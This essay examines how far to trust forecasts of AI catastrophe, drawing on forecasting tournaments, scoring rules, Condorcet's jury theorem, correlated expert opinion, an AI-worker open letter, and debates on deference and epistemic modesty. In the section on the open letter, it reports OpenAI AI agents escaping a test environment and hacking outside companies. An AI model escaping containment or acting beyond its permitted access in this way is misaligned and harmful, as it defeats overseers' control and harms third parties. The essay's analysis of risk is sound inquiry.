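The AI experts' estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', and their estimate for 2030 was 200 times as high. The superforecasters still considered AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction by 2100, although they thought nuclear war more likely to kill a tenth of humanity. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

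A follow-up survey asked participants to assume that AGI, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or change the world as profoundly, would exist by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The gap shrank only from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of the disagreement was about what would happen after AGI arrived, not whether it would.

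The experts may not have been typical of their fields. In the comments on the announcement, one reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another cited the full report's figure that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who stay in a debate about existential risk for months may be unusually willing to take it seriously.

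Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on the format in which people give them. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a weaker effect among experts and superforecasters, who have more practice with probabilities, but the tournament did not test this. The difference between 0.38% and 3% would mean little if a change of format could shift either number tenfold.

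### Why the argument did not end

Karger and colleagues, who ran the tournament, find it puzzling that four months of debate changed so few minds, if the participants were weighing the evidence according to probability theory. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their opinions when they face little risk of being embarrassed by later events. The participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme answers to long-range questions but not to short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried other participants were. These results fit the suggestion, but they would also fit a sincere belief that the danger will only come later.

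According to the discussion of the announcement, the most and least worried participants agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-range indicators. Scoring can separate people only where they disagree, so the dispute is hard to settle with early results. Suppose one camp gives each of 45 events a 50% chance, the other gives each a 55% chance, and 55% is the true chance. The 45 results would typically favour the second camp by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.25.

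Other good forecasters also disagree with the superforecasters about AI. Hadshar lists a 1.9% forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 on Metaculus, five times the superforecasters' figure. Commenters on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* pointed to a large gap between the tournament's superforecasters and Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, although the two groups answered somewhat different questions. A reader who decides to trust forecasters with good track records still has to choose between them.

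### How the early questions turned out

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more. Three of the four AI questions were about tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The fourth was about when an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

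| Probability given to what happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

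On both subjects, the experts had expected more change than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their advantage on the AI questions may therefore come more from a general tendency to expect rapid technical progress than from special insight into AI, although different experts answered the two sets of questions.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant fields had nearly identical scores. Both did much better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants could not beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

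Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Such questions favored these simple rules, and they would make any human forecaster who always expects little to happen look more skilled than they are.

The institute also compared people's accuracy so far with their estimates of existential risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Identifying the most accurate quarter of participants therefore did not clearly show whose long-range estimates to believe. Short-range skill could still be useful for judging existential risk. The tournament had little chance of detecting a connection, because there were only 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, and the two camps often agreed about the near future.

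Some harder tests resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

### What forecasters expected by 2026

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have a larger impact on society by 2040 than they had a year earlier.

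The panel also predicted when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, an AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median chance of this agreement before 2100 was 80%. Assuming agreement by then, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, although the superforecasters had been the more sceptical group about AI progress in 2022.

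Convergence does not make either date reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026), which covers an earlier round, notes that recent test results suggest the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. Forecasters had already seen benchmark records fall in 2025, but may have changed their new forecasts too little.

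One LEAP question also shows how easily a forecast can be misread. Panellists predicted what share of the panel would say in December 2030 that each of three scenarios, with slow, moderate or rapid AI progress, had come closest to reality. The institute reported these predicted shares as probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* objects that someone 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario gives the same answer as someone 99% sure of it.

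How much this matters depends on how much the panel agrees in 2030. If everyone will agree, a panellist who gives the slow scenario a 30% chance should also predict an average share of 30%. If the panel will split 30 to 70 whatever happens, a prediction of 30% gives no information about the pace of AI. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* credits the institute with agreeing to correct a related problem, which was that it had not made clear that the figures were about which scenario would fit best rather than whether any of them would happen exactly as described.

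### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

People who expected faster progress have made the opposite mistake. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a detailed scenario in which AI systems automate AI research within about two years and soon far surpass humans. Its authors later graded it and found that progress had been slower than predicted.

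They deserve credit for publishing a scenario specific enough to be wrong and then checking it. But a scenario describes one path without giving a probability for each step, so neither the Brier score nor the logarithmic score applies. The check shows that they expected events too soon, but not whether they were more confident than the evidence justified.

Superforecasters expected too little progress on the benchmarks, and *AI 2027* predicted too much progress overall. A reader who averaged the two forecasts might have been closer to the actual pace of AI progress. That tells us little about forecasts of extinction, where no result will show whether to favor an estimate above or below the average.

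### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky's record

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, responded in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*. Garfinkel agreed that AI risk deserved extremely serious attention and that people should read Yudkowsky's arguments, but he thought they should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to any other intelligent person who had spent a long time on the subject. His own estimate of existential risk from AI this century was in the low-to-middle single digits, in percent.

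Garfinkel relied on Yudkowsky's earlier predictions. In an essay he last revised in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and he thought it would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligent AI came first. In 2001 he expected his own small institute to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Neither technology had appeared by those dates.

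Other examples are less clear. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team with modest computing power finding a few deep insights and writing a program that would improve itself and quickly transform the world. AI progress since then has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's side better. Garfinkel also thinks Yudkowsky treated his early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive when they had important gaps, but anyone who finds those arguments stronger than Garfinkel does won't count that as a mistake.

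Garfinkel admits that he chose the examples because they were bad, which limits how much they can show. If someone makes forty bold predictions, gives each a 90% chance and is perfectly calibrated, about four will fail. A critic who lists only the failures could make that person look reckless. Garfinkel defends his selection on the grounds that many people already respected Yudkowsky highly and that Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes. The list is a fair correction for readers who had heard only of those successes, but no one can use it to work out how much to discount Yudkowsky's current estimate.

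#### Originality or calibration?

A fellow researcher objected strongly in the comments. He argued that anyone who says something important in a new field will have a mixed record, and that people with clean records have mostly avoided large claims. He thought deference was most useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously. Yudkowsky, he said, had recognised the danger of AI long before most people, and many who knew the subject had moved towards his view over the previous decade.

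Garfinkel replied that someone can be an unusually original thinker without their probability estimates deserving unusual weight. By 2022 his readers already took the risk seriously and needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was closer to 5% or 99%.

The critic thought that few decisions depended on this. He proposed correcting for overconfidence instead of ignoring the overconfident person. Suppose the value of a research project depends on a claim that Yudkowsky considers 90% likely and everyone else considers 10% likely. A reader who halves Yudkowsky's estimate to 45% and gives it 30% of the weight arrives at 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%. The project looks about twice as valuable to this reader as it does to someone who ignores Yudkowsky, and estimates of a project's value are often uncertain by more than a factor of two.

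Another researcher answered that the difference could be far larger. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing human extinction from an engineered virus matters in only one future out of 10,000, because AI destroys humanity in the others. If the chance is 50%, the same work matters in half of all futures, which makes it 5,000 times as valuable.

The critic's correction would remove nearly all of this difference, because halving 99.99% brings it to about 50%. But the decision then depends on the size of the correction, so the critic has to justify halving the figure rather than dividing it by ten or leaving it alone. Only a person's record can show how overconfident they tend to be, so the critic needs the kind of evidence Garfinkel collected, preferably a complete version that includes the successes. Originality is a good reason to study someone's arguments, but it doesn't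 show how much to discount their forecasts.

### Larsen on deferring to superforecasters

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued the opposite in 2026, saying that superforecasters' views on AI should hardly change anyone's mind. He would defer to people who have a good track record in exactly the relevant field, or who come from a field such as mathematics, where answers can be checked and selection strongly favors people who get them right. He would also defer to people who keep making arguments he can see are correct, and to honest people who are much more intelligent than he is.

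Larsen thinks superforecasters meet none of these conditions on AI. He says they repeatedly underestimated progress on benchmarks and were selected much less rigorously than mathematicians are. The few he had talked to seemed sensible but knew little about AI, and mainly argued that new technologies rarely cause extinction. He thinks past inventions are the wrong reference class, because superintelligent AI would be more like a new and smarter species than an ordinary invention.

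Some people with forecasting experience agreed. A former Metaculus employee reported that many of the professional forecasters he had questioned had barely heard the arguments for AI risk and had no interest in them. Another commenter thought that the value of specialist knowledge depends on the question. Nobody would ask a superforecaster to choose a chess move, but it is unclear whether long-range AI questions are more like chess or geopolitics.

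A defender of superforecasters replied that questions about AI risk combine technology, regulation and how quickly businesses adopt new tools, and that nobody has a proven record in all of these. Without verified experts, the defender argued, people tend to give more weight to their own opinions, which are also unverified. The defender added that Larsen had used his own view of AI to decide that superforecasters reason badly about it. Larsen agreed that he had, but said that judging someone's arguments is one legitimate way to decide whether to trust them. The defender agreed that the benchmark results should reduce trust in superforecasters, and wanted somebody to calculate by how much.

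For the four AI results in the 2022 tournament, dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives likelihood ratios of about 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. Together these would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if the results were independent, but they were not, because the same rapid improvement in language models probably explains most of them. If all four count as one piece of evidence of average strength, the ratio is about 2.8 to 1. The right value lies between 2.8 and 65, which is enough to justify listening to AI experts more than to superforecasters about what AI will soon be able to do.

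The same discount is harder to apply to forecasts of extinction. Even when superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, against the experts' 6%. Correcting their mistake about the speed of AI would therefore close only part of the gap. The date matters somewhat, since an earlier AGI would leave more time for disaster, and superforecasters gave 3% when the period ran to 2200. Larsen might answer that people who misjudged the speed of AI probably also misunderstand what AGI would do. That may be true, but the benchmark results did not test it.

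### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerator?

A forecaster with a perfect record on ordinary questions might still exaggerate small risks. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes a thought experiment in which distinguishing a perfect forecaster from one who never gives a probability below 1% takes around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score.

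These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the two forecasters predict different events. One may therefore score better just because the events happened to suit her forecasts. In a real tournament, everyone answers the same questions.

With true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. On such events the perfect forecaster gains an average of about 0.0025 in logarithmic score, so her average lead over all events is about 0.000025. To be 95% sure that she will finish ahead, the number of forecasts has to be about

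N = 1.645² × V ÷ (average lead)²

where V is the variance of the difference between the two forecasters' scores on a single event. It measures how much luck moves them apart.

If the two predict different events, V is 0.5 and N is about 2 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor got a smaller number because they kept only the powers of the 1% floor and dropped the constants. If the two predict the same events, their scores are identical on every event with a true probability above 1%, so luck on those events cancels out. V then falls to about 0.000025 and N to about 110,000. If every event has a true probability below 1%, about 1,100 forecasts are enough.

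| What the two forecasters predict | Forecasts needed, logarithmic score | Forecasts needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events, probabilities from 0 to 100% | about 2 billion | about 2 trillion |
| The same events, probabilities from 0 to 100% | about 110,000 | about 81,000 |
| The same events, all below 1% | about 1,100 | about 810 |

A thousand questions is a lot, but a large forecasting website could collect that many, and hundreds of people could answer them at once. Asking about the same rare events also makes the Brier score slightly more efficient than the logarithmic score, although the Brier score looks a thousand times worse in the original version.

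Narayanan and Kapoor worry about a much larger exaggeration than this, and one that is much easier to detect. They compare a forecaster who puts the probability of extinction from AI at 1% with one who puts it at one in a million. Suppose each gave their same figure for 300 separate events of a comparable kind, and none occurred. If 1% was right for every event, the probability that none would occur was 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If one in a million was right, that outcome was almost certain. The result favours the lower figure by about 20 to 1.

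The logarithmic score would reflect the same evidence. The forecaster who said 1% would finish about 3 points behind, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. If just one of the 300 events occurred, the evidence would instead favour the 1% forecaster by about 500 to 1. A few hundred questions can therefore reveal a large error in either direction.

### The missing questions

Nobody can write those 300 questions for extinction from AI. They would have to cover separate dangers similar enough that a forecaster who overestimates one is likely to overestimate the others. Palladium's list of technologies that people once expected to destroy civilisation has only four entries. If a forecaster had given each a 1% chance of doing so, civilisation's survival of all four would favour a forecast of no risk over that one by only 1.04 to 1.

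Asking every year whether AI has caused extinction would not help much either. The years are not independent, and a safe year with weak AI systems is little evidence about a later year with powerful ones. A forecaster could also assign nearly all of the 1% to the decade after AGI, and then the safe years before AGI would not count against her forecast.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection therefore holds up better than their calculation. They imagine someone with an excellent record of predicting elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe the announcement, because skill at predicting elections is not evidence about aliens. But they think a record of predicting AI milestones is evidence about someone's future milestone forecasts, since there are many milestones and they are reasonably alike.

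In the 2022 tournament, people who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Part of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from a general habit of giving high or low numbers to frightening events. Organisers could test for this habit by asking several hundred questions about smaller disasters, such as whether a particular disease will kill 10,000 people or a particular dam will fail within a year. If someone gives every event a 1% chance and none occur, they probably exaggerate small risks in general, and readers would have reason to lower that person's figure for AI. Someone who passes the test could still be wrong about AI for unrelated reasons.

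## How much agreement among experts is worth

Nobody has a record that would justify taking their word on AI catastrophe, but on some questions many experts together are more reliable than any one of them. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a result now known as the jury theorem. If each member of a group has the same chance, above one half, of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member. The majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

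If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of 3, 85% in a group of 25 and 98% in a group of 101. The theorem also implies that larger groups do worse when each member is right less than half the time. If each member is right 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

Unanimous agreement is stronger evidence than a bare majority. An expert who is right 60% of the time, whichever answer is true, provides a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If 25 such experts independently say yes, the ratios multiply to 1.5²⁵, or about 25,000 to 1.

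### Experts who share their mistakes

The theorem can fail badly when experts make the same mistakes. An expert's error may have a private part and a part that everyone in the field shares, perhaps because they all learned from the same teachers. Averaging many opinions cancels most of the private errors but leaves the shared error unchanged.

The correlation r measures how closely two experts' errors move together, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. (It is unrelated to the r that stands for returns to research effort.) If each estimate has an error variance of σ², the average of n estimates has a variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent estimates has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

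m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation r | 25 experts count as | 1,100 experts count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 1,100 | none |
| 0.01 | 20.2 | 91.7 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

The effective number of experts has an upper limit of 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.5 no crowd is worth more than two independent experts. Adding 1,075 people to the group of 25 raises its effective number by less than 0.1. Adding one equally good expert whose errors are independent of theirs raises it by 1, provided the reader gives that expert enough weight. Correlation also makes unanimity much weaker evidence. As a rough guide, 25 unanimous experts with a correlation of 0.5 give a ratio of 1.5 to the power of 1.9, or about 2.2 to 1, instead of the 25,000 to 1 they would give if they were independent.

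Experts can agree without having correlated errors. Doctors, for example, agree that smoking causes lung cancer because many separate lines of research support that conclusion. Nobody can measure how correlated experts' errors are in forecasts of AI catastrophe, since that would require knowing how wrong the forecasts are. A reader has to look instead at how the experts came to agree.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

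On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The list of signatories that a GitHub user copied that day (akrolsmir, 2026) had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. It included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison (2026) gives a count of 1,324 on 2 August.

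Suppose a reader gives a claim a credence of 10% and treats one signatory's endorsement as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If all 1,134 signatories endorsed the claim and their errors were independent, the combined ratio would be about 10²⁰⁰ to 1, which no sensible person would accept. If their errors had a correlation of 0.1, the ratio would be about 56, and her credence would rise to 86%. At a correlation of 0.5, the ratio would be about 2.25, and her credence would rise only to 20%. The weight of their agreement therefore depends far more on how they formed their opinions than on how many signed.

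How much the signatories' agreement is worth also depends on what they signed. They see "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond human understanding or control, but they give no probability or date and don't mention extinction. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they do not ask any company to slow down now. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises the letter's vagueness because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. He also quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who objects that "emerging risks" could mean today's security failures or the replacement of humanity.

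The signatories' beliefs differ widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer of Meta considers good outcomes the most likely. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks trying to control the pace could do more harm than good, but would rather people planned it carefully than improvised it in a crisis. People who support a request for such different reasons are less likely to all be making the same mistake, so the letter is better evidence for preparing than for any particular forecast.

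Other facts suggest a high correlation. According to a tally that Mowshowitz quotes, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The DeepMind share is probably too high, since some signatories work in other parts of Google. Anthropic's chief executive signed the letter and the company endorsed it, which presumably made signing easier there. People who worry about AI may also be more likely to join Anthropic. Overall, about 4% of the staff counted had signed, but the rest did not necessarily disagree, because many may not have seen the letter on its first day.

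The signatories had also just seen the same alarming news. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. If one incident makes a thousand people more worried, a reader who already knows about the incident should not count it as a thousand pieces of evidence.

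The head of an AI watchdog group told Nolan that agreement among such bitter rivals was striking. Rivalry does make agreement more informative. Suppose the correlation between opinions is 0.5 for colleagues but only 0.2 for people at different companies. Large groups from four companies, weighted equally, would then be worth about 3.6 independent opinions, compared with 2 if the correlation were 0.5 between everyone. But the companies also share staff. John Schulman, for example, co-founded OpenAI, moved to Anthropic and signed as chief scientist of a third company, Thinking Machines.

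The signatures show that heads of research and ordinary engineers, not only outsiders and safety teams, worry about losing control of AI. They are also fairly good evidence that automated AI research may be near, because many signatories can watch it happening at work. Alex Cloud of Anthropic says he used to write his own code and now gives instructions to the company's AI, which runs the experiments. But nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe by watching an AI run experiments.

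### How opinions become correlated

Selection can produce agreement among experts even if they never influence each other. Suppose 1,000 people hear the arguments for AI catastrophe. If the arguments are sound, they persuade 200 people, and if they are unsound, they persuade 100. Everyone who is persuaded joins the field, and nobody else does. A survey of the field would find complete agreement in both cases, so the agreement is no evidence that the arguments are sound. The share of listeners who were persuaded would be evidence, but nobody keeps a record of those who weren't.

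When people inside the field defer to one another, outsiders count the same opinion more than once. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) gives an example. Adam gives a claim a credence of 80% and Beatrice gives it 40%. Beatrice moves to 60% after hearing Adam's view, but Adam doesn't change his. Charlie, whose own view is 40%, averages it with their stated credences and also arrives at 60%. The average of the three original opinions is about 53%, so Charlie has counted Adam one and a half times. Someone who now averages the three stated credences gets 67%. The three could avoid the problem by stating their independent impressions separately from what they believe after hearing from others.

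*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) shows how concentrated deference can be. In October 2022, 91 users of two online forums named the people whose views on AI timelines they relied on most. They named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, at least twice as often as anyone else. Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky were also among the most popular answers, and Clarke groups both with Cotra because their views rest on similar assumptions or arguments. The respondents volunteered, and some may have claimed a view of their own because it sounds better, so actual deference could be higher.

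A commenter on Lewis's essay simulated a crowd guessing the weight of a cow, one person at a time. Each guess mixes the person's own observation with the average of the guesses so far. The more people rely on that average, the more slowly the crowd approaches the cow's true weight. If a hundred people give the average no weight, their final average is worth a hundred independent observations. At 50% weight it is worth about 42, at 80% about 5, and at 90% about 2. Yet each person still has a reason to defer, because at 80% the last person's expected squared error is about 84% smaller than if she had used her own observation alone.

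Early opinions can also start a cascade. Suppose people judge a claim one after another, starting from even odds, and each has private evidence that points the right way 60% of the time. They can see earlier answers but not the evidence behind them. If the first two people both say yes, the third should say yes even if her own evidence points to no, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The fourth person learns nothing new from her answer, so he should also say yes, and so should everyone after him. If the first two disagree, their answers cancel out and the process starts again. A cascade reaches the wrong answer about 31% of the time, however many people join it. *Dangers of deference* adds that the problem gets worse when people choose whom to follow by how many others already follow them.

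A cascade can collapse when someone publishes new evidence, but an echo chamber is harder to break. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes echo chambers from bubbles. People in a bubble don't hear opposing views, often by accident, and exposure to those views may be enough to help them. Members of an echo chamber do hear the other side, but they have learned to distrust anyone outside the group. If their leaders predicted attacks from outsiders, criticism can strengthen members' trust in those leaders.

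Both sides of the debate about AI have habits that could create echo chambers. Someone who dismisses every sceptic as ignorant of the arguments, or every worried researcher as a salesman, can reject any testimony from the other side. But a group can agree without being an echo chamber, and the specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were at least listening to each other.

### What deference costs a research community

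A researcher who defers may form a more accurate belief but still make the field worse at finding the truth. Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Deferring*, argues that researchers learn faster when they act on their own view of a problem, because the results show them where that view is wrong. Someone who has adopted another person's forecast doesn't know which events should change it. People who forget that they took a belief from someone else may also fail to notice when they have learned enough to judge the question themselves.

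Information also gets lost as an expert's view passes from person to person. A student who guesses an expert's advice from one article can't describe her own situation to him or ask him a question. When the expert changes his mind, people who heard his view secondhand may keep repeating the old one for some time. If people don't say when they are deferring, nobody can tell how many reached the view independently.

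*Deference Culture in EA* (Joey, 2022) describes frequent conversations with highly involved members of the effective altruism movement who defer on which causes to support or which career to choose without investigating for themselves. In March 2026 a contributor to the movement's forum described feeling less clever and less informed than everyone who had published a forecast of AI timelines. The contributor half-jokingly considered assigning each forecaster a face of a die, rolling it and planning a career around the result, but eventually decided that it was better to study the question. Useful work on AI requires knowing why experts believe what they do, and even choosing an expert takes judgement about the subject. Surveys and prediction markets also depend on some participants thinking independently, so if everyone copied the forecast, there would be no independent judgement behind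 it.

Cotton-Barratt recommends deferring early in learning an established subject, or on topics a person doesn't plan to master, and asking questions along the way. He would also rather have a whole community openly rely on one expert report than have its members unknowingly repeat each other. He thinks organisations should be willing to ask staff to carry out a plan they doubt. Otherwise leaders may use social pressure to make everyone believe in the plan, which damages people's judgement and coordinates them less well.

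### The dispute over epistemic modesty

People can also trust themselves too much. Lewis argues that in virtually all cases you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of one other epistemic peer, meaning someone as likely as you to be right about the question. His practical rule is to find the experts on a question and believe them if they agree, but to have little confidence in any answer if they don't. This is different from deferring to a single person. Rice points out in *Epistemic deference* that a modest person averages many views, so someone who defers to only one person can be quite immodest.

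Eliezer Yudkowsky defends the opposite position in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), whose first chapter is *Inadequacy and Modesty*. He argues that stock prices are hard to beat because anyone who spots a mistake can make money by correcting it. In many institutions, he argues, nobody gains by fixing an error, so it can survive even when many people could see it. One of his main examples is the Bank of Japan. He thought it was creating too little money and that its officials had little personal stake in doing better. *Book review* (2017), on the Bayesian Investor blog, places the book between excessive respect for prestigious institutions and the cynicism of most outsiders.

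Lewis argues from symmetry. If Adam and Beatrice are peers and have shared all their evidence, a neutral observer who knew only their credences of 80% and 40% would choose 60%. Adam has no better reason than the observer to favour his own number, so he should choose 60% too. Yudkowsky accepts the mathematician Robert Aumann's 1976 proof that ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions would not go on disagreeing, but he denies that real people become more rational by averaging their views.

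The symmetry argument is strong when two people are peers and have discussed everything. Lewis also applies it to peers who know only each other's credences, where it can fail. Suppose two people both start at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Each then finds separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, which brings each to 25%. Averaging leaves them at 25%, but their combined evidence has a likelihood ratio of 9, so they should be at 50%.

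Lewis also relies on the accuracy of crowds. He points out that if individual errors are independent, the average of a hundred guesses has an error ten times smaller than a typical single guess. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1, the average's error is only about three times smaller, which is still a large improvement. But this argument gives less support to his rule when a field selects its members by their beliefs.

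His remaining premise is that experts usually know much more than outsiders. He compares an outsider's brain to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock. Yudkowsky answers that a field produces accurate clocks only if it rewards accuracy. *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot* agrees with him that people should judge this case by case, but finds the point fairly obvious. The real disagreement is about how often experts fail and whether outsiders can tell when they do. In a comment below his essay, Lewis reduces Yudkowsky's position to the claims that such failures are reasonably common and that people like Yudkowsky can reliably identify them.

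Whether an outsider should defer to experts depends on how often they are wrong as well as on how well she can spot their mistakes. Suppose she notices 80% of their mistakes but also wrongly sees a mistake in 10% of their correct answers. If the experts are wrong on 5% of 1,000 questions, she spots 40 real mistakes and imagines another 95. She would be right only about 30% of the time when she overruled them, so she should defer. In a field where the experts are wrong on 40% of 1,000 questions, she spots 320 real mistakes and imagines 60 with the same skill. She would then be right about 84% of the time when she overruled them, so she should not defer.

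Lewis thinks the evidence for outsiders' skill is poor. He grants Yudkowsky's circle one big success, recognising the importance of AI, but little else. He says Yudkowsky took his argument about the Bank of Japan from a recognised authority, and that his medical example involves a single patient. Others in the discussion disagreed and thought the circle had a very good record. Yudkowsky warns in *Living in an Inadequate World* that trying to model how institutions fail is "a pretty perilous undertaking". According to a review of *Knowing Our Limits*, Nathan Ballantyne argues in the book that amateurs can fairly easily find evidence that they are bad at judging which of two conflicting experts is more reliable.

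The case for modesty is stronger on questions where people can spot mistakes and gain by correcting them, such as the price of a large company's shares or the contents of a chemistry textbook. Yudkowsky's view is stronger where a few officials decide, critics can't profit from being right and the results take years to appear. It is also stronger when an outsider has information the expert lacks. A patient who knows that a treatment has failed can reasonably doubt the diagnosis, even if her doctor was right to try the most likely explanation first.

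Experts disagree about the risk of AI catastrophe, so Lewis's rule implies that a reader should not be confident that the risk is negligible or that disaster is nearly certain. Yudkowsky's claim that experts may fail is easy to accept here, but nobody can show that outsiders reliably notice when experts are wrong.

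## Scientific standards of proof and early warnings

Scientists also have trouble noticing when they are wrong, so their institutions try not to depend on anyone's good judgement. Ajeya Cotra compares these institutions to courts in a 2026 Planned Obsolescence essay subtitled *Will we agree about AI risks in time?* A judge keeps rumours about the defendant's whereabouts from the jury, even if such rumours are more common about guilty defendants than innocent ones. Researchers are similarly expected to say in advance how they will analyse their data, submit their work to reviewers, and describe it well enough for others to repeat it.

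### Why science ignores some of the evidence

An ideal reasoner would use every piece of evidence, however weak. Suppose she gives a claim 10% credence and then finds five independent hints that it is true, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. Their combined ratio is 2⁵ = 32, which raises her credence to 78%. A court or journal that admitted none of the hints would leave the credence at 10%.

But hints are easy to collect selectively. Anyone who goes through a hundred facts about an innocent man will find a few that look suspicious, and a list of only those facts is almost worthless as evidence. Outsiders often can't tell an honest list from a selective one, but they can check whether a study followed a plan published beforehand. Cotra argues that science relies on such rules because personal virtue is harder to verify.

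Strict standards also help people who start with different beliefs to agree. Suppose one person thinks a claim is 1% likely and another thinks it is 50% likely. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would move them to 9% and 91%, so they would still disagree. A ratio of 10,000 would move them to 99% and 99.99%, but nobody has evidence that strong about AI catastrophe.

In a 2008 post, *Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality*, Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly argued that scientific standards require overwhelming experimental evidence because we can't rely on individual scientists to reason well from less. Someone who does reason well may therefore reach the right answer sooner. Another post from the same series, *When Science Can't Help*, adds that the rules of science give little help in choosing what to test. A scientist can spend ten years testing a foolish theory and accept the negative result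 without breaking a rule.

Yudkowsky's advice is for individuals, and his failed predictions about nanotechnology show how it can go wrong. It gives governments no way to tell which of their advisers reason well. Cotra shares his worry that science is slow but still wants policy to stay close to it. She expects that looser standards would be much more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to careful AI regulation.

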